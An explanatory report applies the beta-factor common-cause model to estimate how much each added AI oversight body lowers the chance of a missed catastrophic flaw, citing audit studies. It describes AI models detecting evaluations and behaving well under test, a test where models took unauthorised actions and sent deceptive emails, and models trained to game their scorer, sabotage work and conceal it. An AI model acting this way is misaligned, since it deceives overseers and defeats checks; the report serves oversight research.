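# How much each added AI oversight body cuts the chance of a missed catastrophic risk

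## The four oversight bodies and what counts as a miss

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do. Before a developer releases one, up to four kinds of organisation may check it for dangers: the developer's own staff, third-party evaluators, a government safety institute and a regulator. This section uses the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without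 meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A catastrophic flaw here means any feature of a model or its safeguards that creates such a risk.

The question is how much each added body lowers the chance that all of them overlook the same catastrophic flaw. Suppose there are four bodies and each overlooks a given flaw 20% of the time, an assumed figure that serves as the reference case throughout. If the four fail independently, the probability that all of them miss the flaw is 0.16%, or once in 625 flaws. If instead a tenth of each body's misses (also an assumed figure) come from some cause that makes all four miss together, the probability rises to about 2%, or roughly once in 50. The flaw then gets past all four about thirteen times as often, even though each body still misses 20% of flaws.

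Both answers take for granted that four working checks exist. In December 2026 that is only partly so.

### The developer

The developer sees the most, because its staff have the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model produces), the training records and the safeguards. Its management chooses and pays the testers and decides when to release the model.

Most large developers set out the rules for these internal checks in a frontier safety framework, a public document that describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear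 power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written promises, not what staff do, so a low score does not necessarily mean a high miss rate. Some of the gaps still bear directly on misses. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most of the documents use phrases like "may consider" for pausing development, and it is often unclear who holds a veto.

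On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. These layers are different from the four oversight bodies in this report. The controls, the internal team and the board committee are all inside the developer, so the accord adds at most one outside check.

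The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

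### Third-party evaluators and auditors

Third-party evaluators are companies, non-profits and academic groups that test models or examine a developer's safety practices from outside. Their access varies widely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most such assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the result is published. Several of these researchers work at organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so they know the arrangements at first hand but also have a stake in wider access.

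Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

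Access can limit an evaluator's independence, just as payment can. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They also ask that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests over time. Since developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, many outside evaluators would not meet these conditions. An outside evaluator cannot stop a release, but it can warn the developer and, if its contract allows, the public.

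The auditors due by 31 December will add to this group, though only in a limited way for now. Each company hires its own. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, which may or may not include testing the model. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep every promise on the list and still release a model in early 2027 before its auditor had reported anything.

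### Safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known government tester. The British government founded it in 2023 without statutory powers to demand or block a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, classes the institute's work as pre-deployment evaluation. Its access can go well beyond that of an ordinary user. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and key safety filters off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. A tester who could use only the finished product, with its filters on, might not have seen any of these actions.

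The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A model's tendency to escape its developer's control is a catastrophic flaw under the California definition, but it falls outside that focus. Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither has developers as clients, but both depend on developers to provide the models.

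The US government added a second voluntary route in 2026. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials completed the detailed framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they had still not released it on 10 September. Nolan's sources describe a review in which officials from several agencies examine only closed models, in versions as close to launch as possible. The review may build on CAISI's own evaluations,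 according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so it makes more sense to count the two together than to add a fifth body.

Similarly, a joint test by the international network of safety institutes should not count as ten checks just because ten institutes put their names on it. Adan and colleagues reviewed the network's three published joint testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for example, contributed annotation and later test tasks but had no documented part in running the models.

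### Regulators

Regulators have legal authority, but in the United States the law mostly gives them documents to review. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state does not test the model or approve its release. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as violating one's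 own framework.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence while the technology is moving fast. Companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims. They concede that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only against fairly egregious conduct. According to Lawfare, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made third-party audits mandatory. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

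New York and Illinois have followed California's model with laws that will take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists the New York law's main requirements as published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

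The EU AI Act goes further. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Disclosures under the Act go directly to regulators, while California's are posted on a public website (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Articles 92 and 93 empower the European Commission to evaluate these models and to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. However, the Act does not require a model to be approved before release.

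This leaves the developer as the only one of the four that routinely decides whether a model is released. Rost therefore treats the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. It also makes the reference case generous to the regulator, which is assumed to catch 80% of flaws, the same as the other bodies, even though an official who reads a developer's summary of its own tests will seldom find a flaw that the tests missed.

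### What counts as a miss

An oversight body **misses** when it fails to flag a catastrophic flaw before release, whether it looked and found nothing or never looked. For example, an institute that tests for biological weapons but not for loss of control misses every loss-of-control flaw.

The **miss rate** is the probability that a given body misses such a flaw. The **joint miss rate** is the probability that every body in the set misses the same flaw.

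Oversight bodies have **independent failures** if learning that one body missed a flaw does not change the probability that another did. Alarms fail independently when each has its own battery and the batteries run down at unrelated times. A **shared cause** is a single circumstance that makes several bodies miss the same flaw, just as a power cut disables all four alarms if they run off the mains without batteries. AI oversight has plausible shared causes. For example, Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and a model that behaves well under test may well do so for the developer, the outside evaluator and the institute alike.

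The calculation also simplifies by considering one flaw at a time and assuming the flaw exists. The 0.16% and the 2% are therefore the chances that an existing flaw gets through, not the chances of a catastrophe. If a model has several flaws, the four bodies have several chances to fail.

The flaw counts as caught if any of the four bodies flags it, even if the other three disagree. This rule doesn't account for false alarms, which in practice can make people slow to believe a true one.

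The final and most favourable assumption is that someone acts on the alarm. The outside bodies have little power to stop a release, and if a developer releases the model despite a warning, the flaw reaches the public just as if every body had missed it. The chance that a flaw reaches the public is therefore at least as high as the joint miss rate and may be a good deal higher.

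## Joint miss rates with and without a shared cause

### Independent misses and fully shared misses

The joint miss rate of 0.16% in the reference case is the product of four miss rates of 20%, assuming the bodies fail independently. Out of 10,000 catastrophic flaws, the developer misses 2,000. The third-party evaluators miss 20% of those, or 400. The safety institute misses 80 of the 400, and the regulator misses 16 of the 80. In general, n bodies that fail independently and each have a miss rate of Q have a joint miss rate of Qⁿ. For one to four bodies in the reference case, that is 20%, 4%, 0.8% and 0.16%.

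The **relative cut** is the percentage by which one added body lowers the joint miss rate. If failures are independent, the relative cut is 80% for every added body, because each one catches 80% of what the others missed. But the number of flaws caught falls with each addition. The second body catches 1,600 that the developer missed, the third catches 320 and the fourth catches 64.

Rausand's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures* start from the rule that the probability of any two failures both occurring equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Multiplying 20% by 20% therefore makes the strong assumption that the misses are independent, so that the 2,000 flaws the developer missed are no harder for the evaluators to find than the 8,000 it caught.

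The usual argument for stacking safety measures relies on the same multiplication. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies it to alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. The paper compares one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten cruder techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Together they would fail a hundred million times less often than the single better technique. But if the ten are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability that all of them fail stays at 0.1. Nine of them then add nothing, and the set is ten times more likely to fail than the single better technique.

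In the reference case, perfect correlation would mean that all four bodies miss the same 2,000 flaws. The joint miss rate would be 20% with any number of bodies, so each body after the first would make a relative cut of zero. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review AI-written code, argues that the joint miss rate of two correlated checkers approaches the miss rate of either one alone, not the product of the two. That is true only when the correlation is nearly complete. With a weaker correlation, two bodies in the reference case have a joint miss rate between 4% and 20%.

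The joint miss rate can also be lower than it would be under independence. Rausand points out that failures can be negatively dependent, so that one makes another less likely. If two bodies each deliberately looked where the other did not, each could miss 20% of flaws without both ever missing the same one. Rausand considers positive dependence more relevant in most risk analyses, and the model below can represent only that kind.

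### Conditional miss rates

Multiplication can still give the right answer when failures are not independent, provided that the right numbers go into it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, show how in an estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
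- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

Humanity survives if any one layer holds, just as a flaw counts as caught if any one body flags it.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 90% chance for each layer it is one in 10,000, and with a 10% chance it is about 66%. An optimist and a pessimist whose estimates of each layer's chance of failure differ by a factor of nine therefore differ by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. Similarly, if four independent oversight bodies each miss 10% of flaws instead of 20%, their joint miss rate is 16 times lower.

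Cappelen and colleagues make each layer's probability conditional on the failure of all the earlier layers. The 50% for the fourth layer, for example, is its chance of holding if the first three have already failed. They can therefore multiply the probabilities without assuming that the layers fail independently.

The corresponding calculation for oversight starts with the share of flaws that the developer misses. This is multiplied by the share of those flaws that the evaluators also miss, and each later factor is the share of the remaining flaws that the next body misses. Entering 20% for all four bodies assumes that the regulator misses only 20% of the flaws that the other three have already missed. But an observer is likely to have each body's miss rate over all flaws, and using that in place of the conditional rate means assuming independence, perhaps without noticing. A shared cause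 raises the conditional miss rates above 20%, and estimating how far requires a model of that cause.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s. A reactor might have several copies of a safety system so that one could fail without harm, but a single event could disable them all. The standard treatment goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) found 20 versions of it, most tailored to particular industries or projects. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the original is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

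The model divides a component's failures into those with a cause that affects only that component and those with a shared cause, which makes every component in the group fail. **Beta (β)** is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause or, as Rausand notes, the probability that a given failure has one. If a component has a failure rate of λ, then βλ comes from shared causes and (1 − β)λ from its own. Engineers apply this to failures per hour of operation, but the same division works for an oversight body's misses per flaw. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each body's misses have a shared cause.

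*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI agents that audit other AI agents and may share a model family, software tools or hosting with them. Its formula for the probability that a fault escapes every auditor is the same as the one derived here for the four bodies.

The derivation starts with the probability c that the shared cause is present for a given flaw. When it is present, every body misses. Each body misses a fraction Q of all flaws, and a fraction β of those misses come from the shared cause, so

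c = βQ.

With Q at 20% and β at 0.1, c is 2%.

Next comes the probability q that a body misses a flaw when the shared cause is absent. A body can miss in two ways. Either the shared cause is present, with probability c, or it is absent, with probability 1 − c, and the body misses the flaw by itself. The two must add up to the body's total miss rate:

Q = c + (1 − c)q, and therefore q = (Q − c)/(1 − c).

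In the example, q is 0.18/0.98, or about 18.4%, which is lower than 20% because the shared cause accounts for some of the misses.

When the shared cause is absent, the bodies fail independently, so all n of them miss with probability qⁿ. Adding the two routes gives

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

For a single body, the formula gives c + (1 − c)q, which equals Q. When β is 0, there is no shared cause and the joint miss rate is Qⁿ. When β is 1, c equals Q and q is zero, so the joint miss rate is 20% for any number of bodies.

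With 10,000 flaws and a β of 0.1, the shared cause is present for 200 flaws, and all four bodies miss them. Of the other 9,800, the developer misses 1,800. The evaluators miss 331 of those 1,800, the institute misses 61 of the 331, and the regulator misses 11 of the 61. Adding the 200 each time gives 2,000 missed flaws with one body, 531 with two, 261 with three and 211 with four. Four independent bodies would have missed 16.

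There can be more than one shared cause. All four bodies might miss one flaw because the model detected that it was being tested, and another because they all relied on the same inaccurate document. Ghanem and Al-Bander combine such causes by multiplying the probabilities that each is absent and subtracting the result from 1. Two causes that are each present for 1% of flaws give a c of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. They acknowledge that this overstates c if both causes work through the same mechanism, because both would then tend to be present for the same flaws.

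Engineers often use a shorter formula, βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ. It also gives Q for a single body, but its result is slightly too low for two or more. At a β of 0.1, it gives 5.24% for two bodies and 2.10% for four, compared with 5.31% and 2.11% from the full formula. The result is low because the second term uses (1 − β)Q, here 18%, which is the share of *all* flaws that a body misses by itself. It should use the share that a body misses among flaws *unaffected by the shared cause*, which is 18.4%. The gap never exceeds 0.13 percentage points in the reference case, so the shortcut does little harm.

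### What each added body contributes

The table below gives the joint miss rate for one to four bodies. Both inputs are assumed. Each body misses 20% of flaws, and β ranges from no sharing to complete sharing. The last column is the **floor**, the level the joint miss rate approaches as the number of bodies exposed to the same shared cause grows.

| β | 1 body | 2 bodies | 3 bodies | 4 bodies | Floor |
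|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 4.00% | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 4.13% | 0.98% | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 4.65% | 1.70% | 1.13% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 5.31% | 2.61% | 2.11% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 6.67% | 4.44% | 4.07% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first column is the same in every row, so someone who examined each body separately would find that each catches 80% of flaws, but could not tell whether β was 0 or 0.5. Yet the joint miss rate of all four bodies is about 63 times as high when β is 0.5 as when it is 0.

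With two bodies, a β of 0.01 raises the joint miss rate only from 4.00% to 4.13%. With four, it more than doubles the rate, from 0.16% to 0.35%. When there are few bodies, most joint misses are coincidences, in which each body misses the same flaw for its own reasons. Each added body makes these coincidences rarer but has no effect on misses from the shared cause.

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, leaving c = βQ as the floor on the joint miss rate. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA paper on engineered systems, states without qualification that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of failure below that of the common cause. Suppose a government wanted a joint miss rate of one in 10,000. Six bodies with miss rates of 20% would achieve it if they were independent, but with a β of 0.1, even six hundred bodies would all miss the same 2%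 of flaws.

The next table shows the relative cut that each added body makes.

| β | 2nd body | 3rd body | 4th body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 76% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 51% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 9% | 1% |

The second body is worth having in every row, since it lowers the joint miss rate by 44% even when half of all misses come from the shared cause. The relative cut from the fourth body depends heavily on β and ranges from 80% down to 1%. Jones similarly finds that, when common causes are significant and failures fairly rare, going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. Ghanem and Al-Bander's curves flatten after three or four auditors, although their curves are for a miss rate of 10% instead of 20%.

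The relative cuts also give the conditional miss rates needed for the multiplication, since a body that makes a relative cut of 19% misses the other 81% of the flaws that reach it. At a β of 0.1, the four conditional miss rates are 20%, 27%, 49% and 81%, and their product is 2.11%. The regulator and the developer in this example each miss 20% of all flaws, but the flaws that reach the fourth check are mostly ones that no body exposed to the shared cause could have caught.

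This happens because each miss is evidence that the shared cause is present. The probability of the shared cause is 2% before any body has looked, 10% (which is β) after one body has missed the flaw, 38% after two misses, and 77% after three. The fourth body is certain to miss if the shared cause is present and misses with probability 18.4% if it is absent, so its chance of missing after three misses is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.184, or about 81%.

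Dung and Mai's ten techniques lose nearly all their advantage in the same way. Each fails with probability 0.1, so a β of 0.1 means they all fail together with probability at least 0.01, the same as the single good technique with which Dung and Mai compare them. The lower the joint failure probability calculated by assuming independence, the fewer shared failures it takes to make that figure badly wrong. Even if only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the ten fail together with probability 0.0001, a million times the figure under independence.

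The floor applies only to bodies exposed to the shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this to compare a few independent checks with many linked ones. In the notation used here, two fully independent bodies have a joint miss rate of Q², while the joint miss rate of linked bodies cannot fall below βQ, however many there are. Two independent bodies therefore catch more flaws than any number of linked ones whenever β is greater than Q, which is 0.2 in the reference case.

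### Equivalent independent bodies

The joint miss rate can also be expressed as a number of independent bodies. The **equivalent independent bodies** are the number of independent bodies, each with the same miss rate Q, that would give the same joint miss rate. Since n independent bodies have a joint miss rate of Qⁿ, solving for n gives

equivalent independent bodies = ln(joint miss rate)/ln(Q),

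where ln is the natural logarithm. At a β of 0.1, ln(0.0211)/ln(0.2) is 2.4. The four bodies therefore give as much protection as 2.4 independent ones. The figure is 3.5 at a β of 0.01, 2.8 at 0.05, 2.0 at 0.2 and 1.4 at 0.5.

Adding more bodies hardly raises these figures. Putting the floor into the formula gives an upper limit of 1 + ln(β)/ln(Q). At a β of 0.1, the limit is 2.43, and four bodies already reach 2.40. At a β of 0.2, no number of linked bodies does better than two independent ones.

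Ghanem and Al-Bander also use the effective number of auditors, a measure from survey statistics. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the misses of any two auditors. In the beta-factor model, ρ equals β(1 − q), so a β of 0.1 gives a correlation of only 0.08. The effective number for four bodies is then 3.2, well above the 2.4 equivalent independent bodies. As more bodies are added, the effective number rises to about 12, while the number of equivalent independent bodies levels off at 2.43.

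The two measures differ because the joint miss rate depends almost entirely on rare events that mislead every body at once. Such events have only a small effect on the effective number, which describes how precisely a group's *average* estimates something. If the concern is that every body misses the same flaw, the effective number makes four linked bodies look better than they are. The small correlation is misleading for the same reason. In this model, a correlation of 0.08 between two bodies makes the joint miss rate of four bodies 13 times as high.

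### When the shared cause dominates

As bodies join, coincidental misses become rarer until the shared cause accounts for most of what gets through. The crossover comes where the two terms of the formula are equal, so that c = (1 − c)qⁿ. Solving for n gives

n* = ln(c/(1 − c))/ln(q).

At a β of 0.1, n* is 2.3. Two bodies both miss 3.3% of all flaws by coincidence and 2% through the shared cause. With three bodies, the coincidental share falls to 0.6% and the shared cause stays at 2%. The value of n* is 3.8 at a β of 0.01, 2.8 at 0.05, 1.8 at 0.2 and 1.0 at 0.5. The last figure follows from the definition of β, since at 0.5 half of a single body's misses come from the shared cause.

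An added body can reduce only the coincidental misses, and it catches a fraction 1 − q of those. It therefore cuts the remaining joint miss rate by 1 − q times the share of joint misses that are coincidental. Once n* bodies are in place, that share is one half or less. At a β of 0.1, any further body cuts the remaining rate by at most 41%, compared with 82% if every remaining miss were coincidental.

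Four bodies are past n* at every nonzero β in the table, even 0.01. At a β of 0.1, the shared cause accounts for 95% of the flaws that get past all four, so an investigator who looked into such a miss would very probably find one explanation for all four failures. Only a tenth of each body's own misses come from the shared cause, but those get past every body, while the other bodies catch most of the rest.

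### Expected misses per hundred releases

The number of missed flaws depends on these percentages and on how many releases contain a catastrophic flaw. Nobody knows how many do, so suppose that 1 release in 20 has one such flaw and the rest have none. A hundred releases then contain five flaws, and five times the joint miss rate is the expected number that get past all the oversight bodies.

With one body, an average of 1 catastrophic flaw gets through per 100 releases. With four independent bodies, the average falls to 0.008, or one in 12,500 releases. If the four bodies' misses can share a cause, it is 0.02 at a β of 0.01, 0.06 at 0.05, 0.11 at 0.1, 0.20 at 0.2 and 0.50 at 0.5. If the industry made 100 such releases a year, which is also an assumed figure, four independent bodies would let a catastrophic flaw through about once in 125 years. Four bodies with a β of 0.1 would let one through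 about every nine and a half years, and with a β of 0.5, about every two years.

If flaws are ten times rarer than assumed, misses are ten times rarer in every case, and a β of 0.1 still produces 13 times as many as independence. A shared cause may persist from one release to the next, as a gap in a widely used set of tests would. The expected number of misses is then the same, but they tend to come in runs, so a long period without a known miss would be weak evidence that the four bodies were working well.

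Under independence, the fourth body prevents one miss in about 3,100 releases. At a β of 0.1, it prevents one in about 4,000. The number of misses it prevents falls by less than a quarter, even though its relative cut in the miss rate falls from 80% to 19%. The relative cut drops so far mainly because the shared cause raises the total number of misses it is measured against. Whether a fourth body is worth its cost depends on the number of misses it prevents, so a shared cause weakens the case for it only moderately at low values of β. At a β of 0.5, the case is much weaker because the fourth body prevents one miss in about 18,000 releases.

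### Limits of the model

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause makes either every body miss or none. Rausand lists this as the model's main limitation, since real causes often affect some members of a group and spare others. The direction of the resulting error depends on how β is estimated. Here, β counts only the causes that affect all four bodies, so the formula leaves out joint misses from causes that affect two or three, and the true joint miss rate is higher than the table shows. If an analyst instead estimates β from how often pairs of bodies miss the same flaw, β includes causes that spare the other two bodies. The formula treats those causes as affecting all four, so the calculated rate is too high.

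Engineering experience shows the second error. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the original model predicts reliability well for systems with two units where one is enough, but underestimates the reliability of systems with more units. The reference case has four bodies where one is enough, so estimating β from data on pairs could introduce the same bias. *Per-State Signatures* fits several failure models to one pairwise β. The models make the same predictions for every pair of components but differ in how often larger groups fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that data on pairs can give only an upper limit for the floor, partly because some flaws may be hard for everyone to find.

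The model also assumes that the bodies have the same miss rate and the same exposure to the shared cause, so the order in which they are added makes no difference. The order matters a great deal if one of the four is a regulator that mostly reads the developer's own documents. According to Rausand, this symmetry assumption also requires that removing some members of a group does not change how the rest perform. That is false too if evaluators test less thoroughly because they expect the safety institute to test thoroughly.

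Rausand's other criticism is that lowering β automatically raises the misses that each body makes by itself, because the total miss rate stays fixed. In the reference case, q rises from 18.4% to 19.2% when β falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A real reform would not normally have this effect. If the bodies stopped relying on the same flawed test, for instance, they would lose some shared misses without gaining any others. Suppose a reform halves c from 2% to 1% and leaves q at 18.4%. Each body's miss rate then falls from 20% to 19.2%, and the joint miss rate of two bodies falls from 5.31% to 4.34%. The table gives 4.65% for a β of 0.05, which understates the benefit. With four bodies, the joint miss rate after the reform is 1.11%, close to the table's 1.13%.

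An alternative called the C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of a component's independent failures instead of all its failures, so reducing the shared part lowers the total. The two models give the same joint miss rate for any one situation and differ only in what they hold constant when the situation changes. The rows of the beta-factor table therefore compare sets of bodies with the same individual miss rates, and do not show the full effect of removing a shared cause.

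Finally, a single β covers every kind of flaw, although shared causes may be common for some kinds and rare for others. This matters little for the overall joint miss rate, provided that a single body's miss rate is the same for every kind. Suppose β is 0 for half of all flaws and 0.2 for the other half. The joint miss rate of four bodies is then the average of 0.16% and 4.07%, or 2.12%, compared with 2.11% when β is 0.1 throughout. An average β is therefore good enough for estimating the overall rate, but about 96% of the flaws that all four bodies miss are of the second kind.

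## How often a single body misses

Nobody has measured how often an oversight body misses a catastrophic flaw, so the 20% in the reference case is an assumption. Measuring the rate would take a large set of models known to have such flaws and a record of which bodies flagged them before release. No such set exists, and a flaw that every body missed would not appear in any record until it caused harm. Researchers have come closest by planting flaws in models and counting how often auditors find them. In some documented cases, an outside body also found a real problem that the developer had missed.

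### Searches for planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran one on a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. That is a miss rate of 25%, close to the assumed 20%, but four teams are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Exactly one team in four would miss 41% of the time if the true miss rate were 20%, and 25% of the time if it were 50%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result concerns a single flaw.

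People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that one agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. A different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The miss rates are therefore 87%, 58% and 30%. The first two may be too low because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent, but the agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that a human auditor would not.

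Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It missed the behaviour 64.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone and 42% of the time with the best additional tool.

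These averages combine very different results. With chat alone, the agent noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also varied with the training method, from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, averaged across tools. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group best resembles future frontier models.

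The AuditBench miss rates may be too high for a real oversight body, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and had to stop after writing roughly 19,000 words. A safety institute can put several experts on a model for weeks. But the rates may also be too low, because the agent, unlike a real body, knew that a flaw was present and could guess ten times. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged by itself.

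A planted flaw is also easier to find in a model that readily discloses it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor examined 163 models with planted biases, and its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily each model disclosed its own bias. The auditor started with ten examples of biased answers, which real evaluators don't get.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a newer tool, an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent using it still missed about four in ten of the AuditBench behaviours, succeeding 59% of the time compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The add-on produced a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models, so the agent had probably seen the evidence in some of the cases it missed. Sheshadri and colleagues observed one such case, in which the agents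 had summaries describing a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation but mistook it for flattery.

The 59% may also be too favourable for frontier models. The researchers trained the add-on on one version of a model, and it works best on behaviours acquired after that version. It correctly described two such behaviours 22% and 26% of the time, compared with 8% and 10% when the same behaviours were there from the start. A flaw from a frontier model's original training is more like a behaviour that was there from the start.

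An automated agent also missed evidence in a test of Anthropic's own pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A human researcher working with the agent correctly classified all five within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear sabotage by the other two, but it left this out when it summarised thousands of conversations.

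The auditor caught all three flaws, a miss rate of zero, but an auditor who misses 20% of such flaws would catch all three about half the time, and one who misses 50% would do so one time in eight. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing and the auditor knew what kind of flaw to look for.

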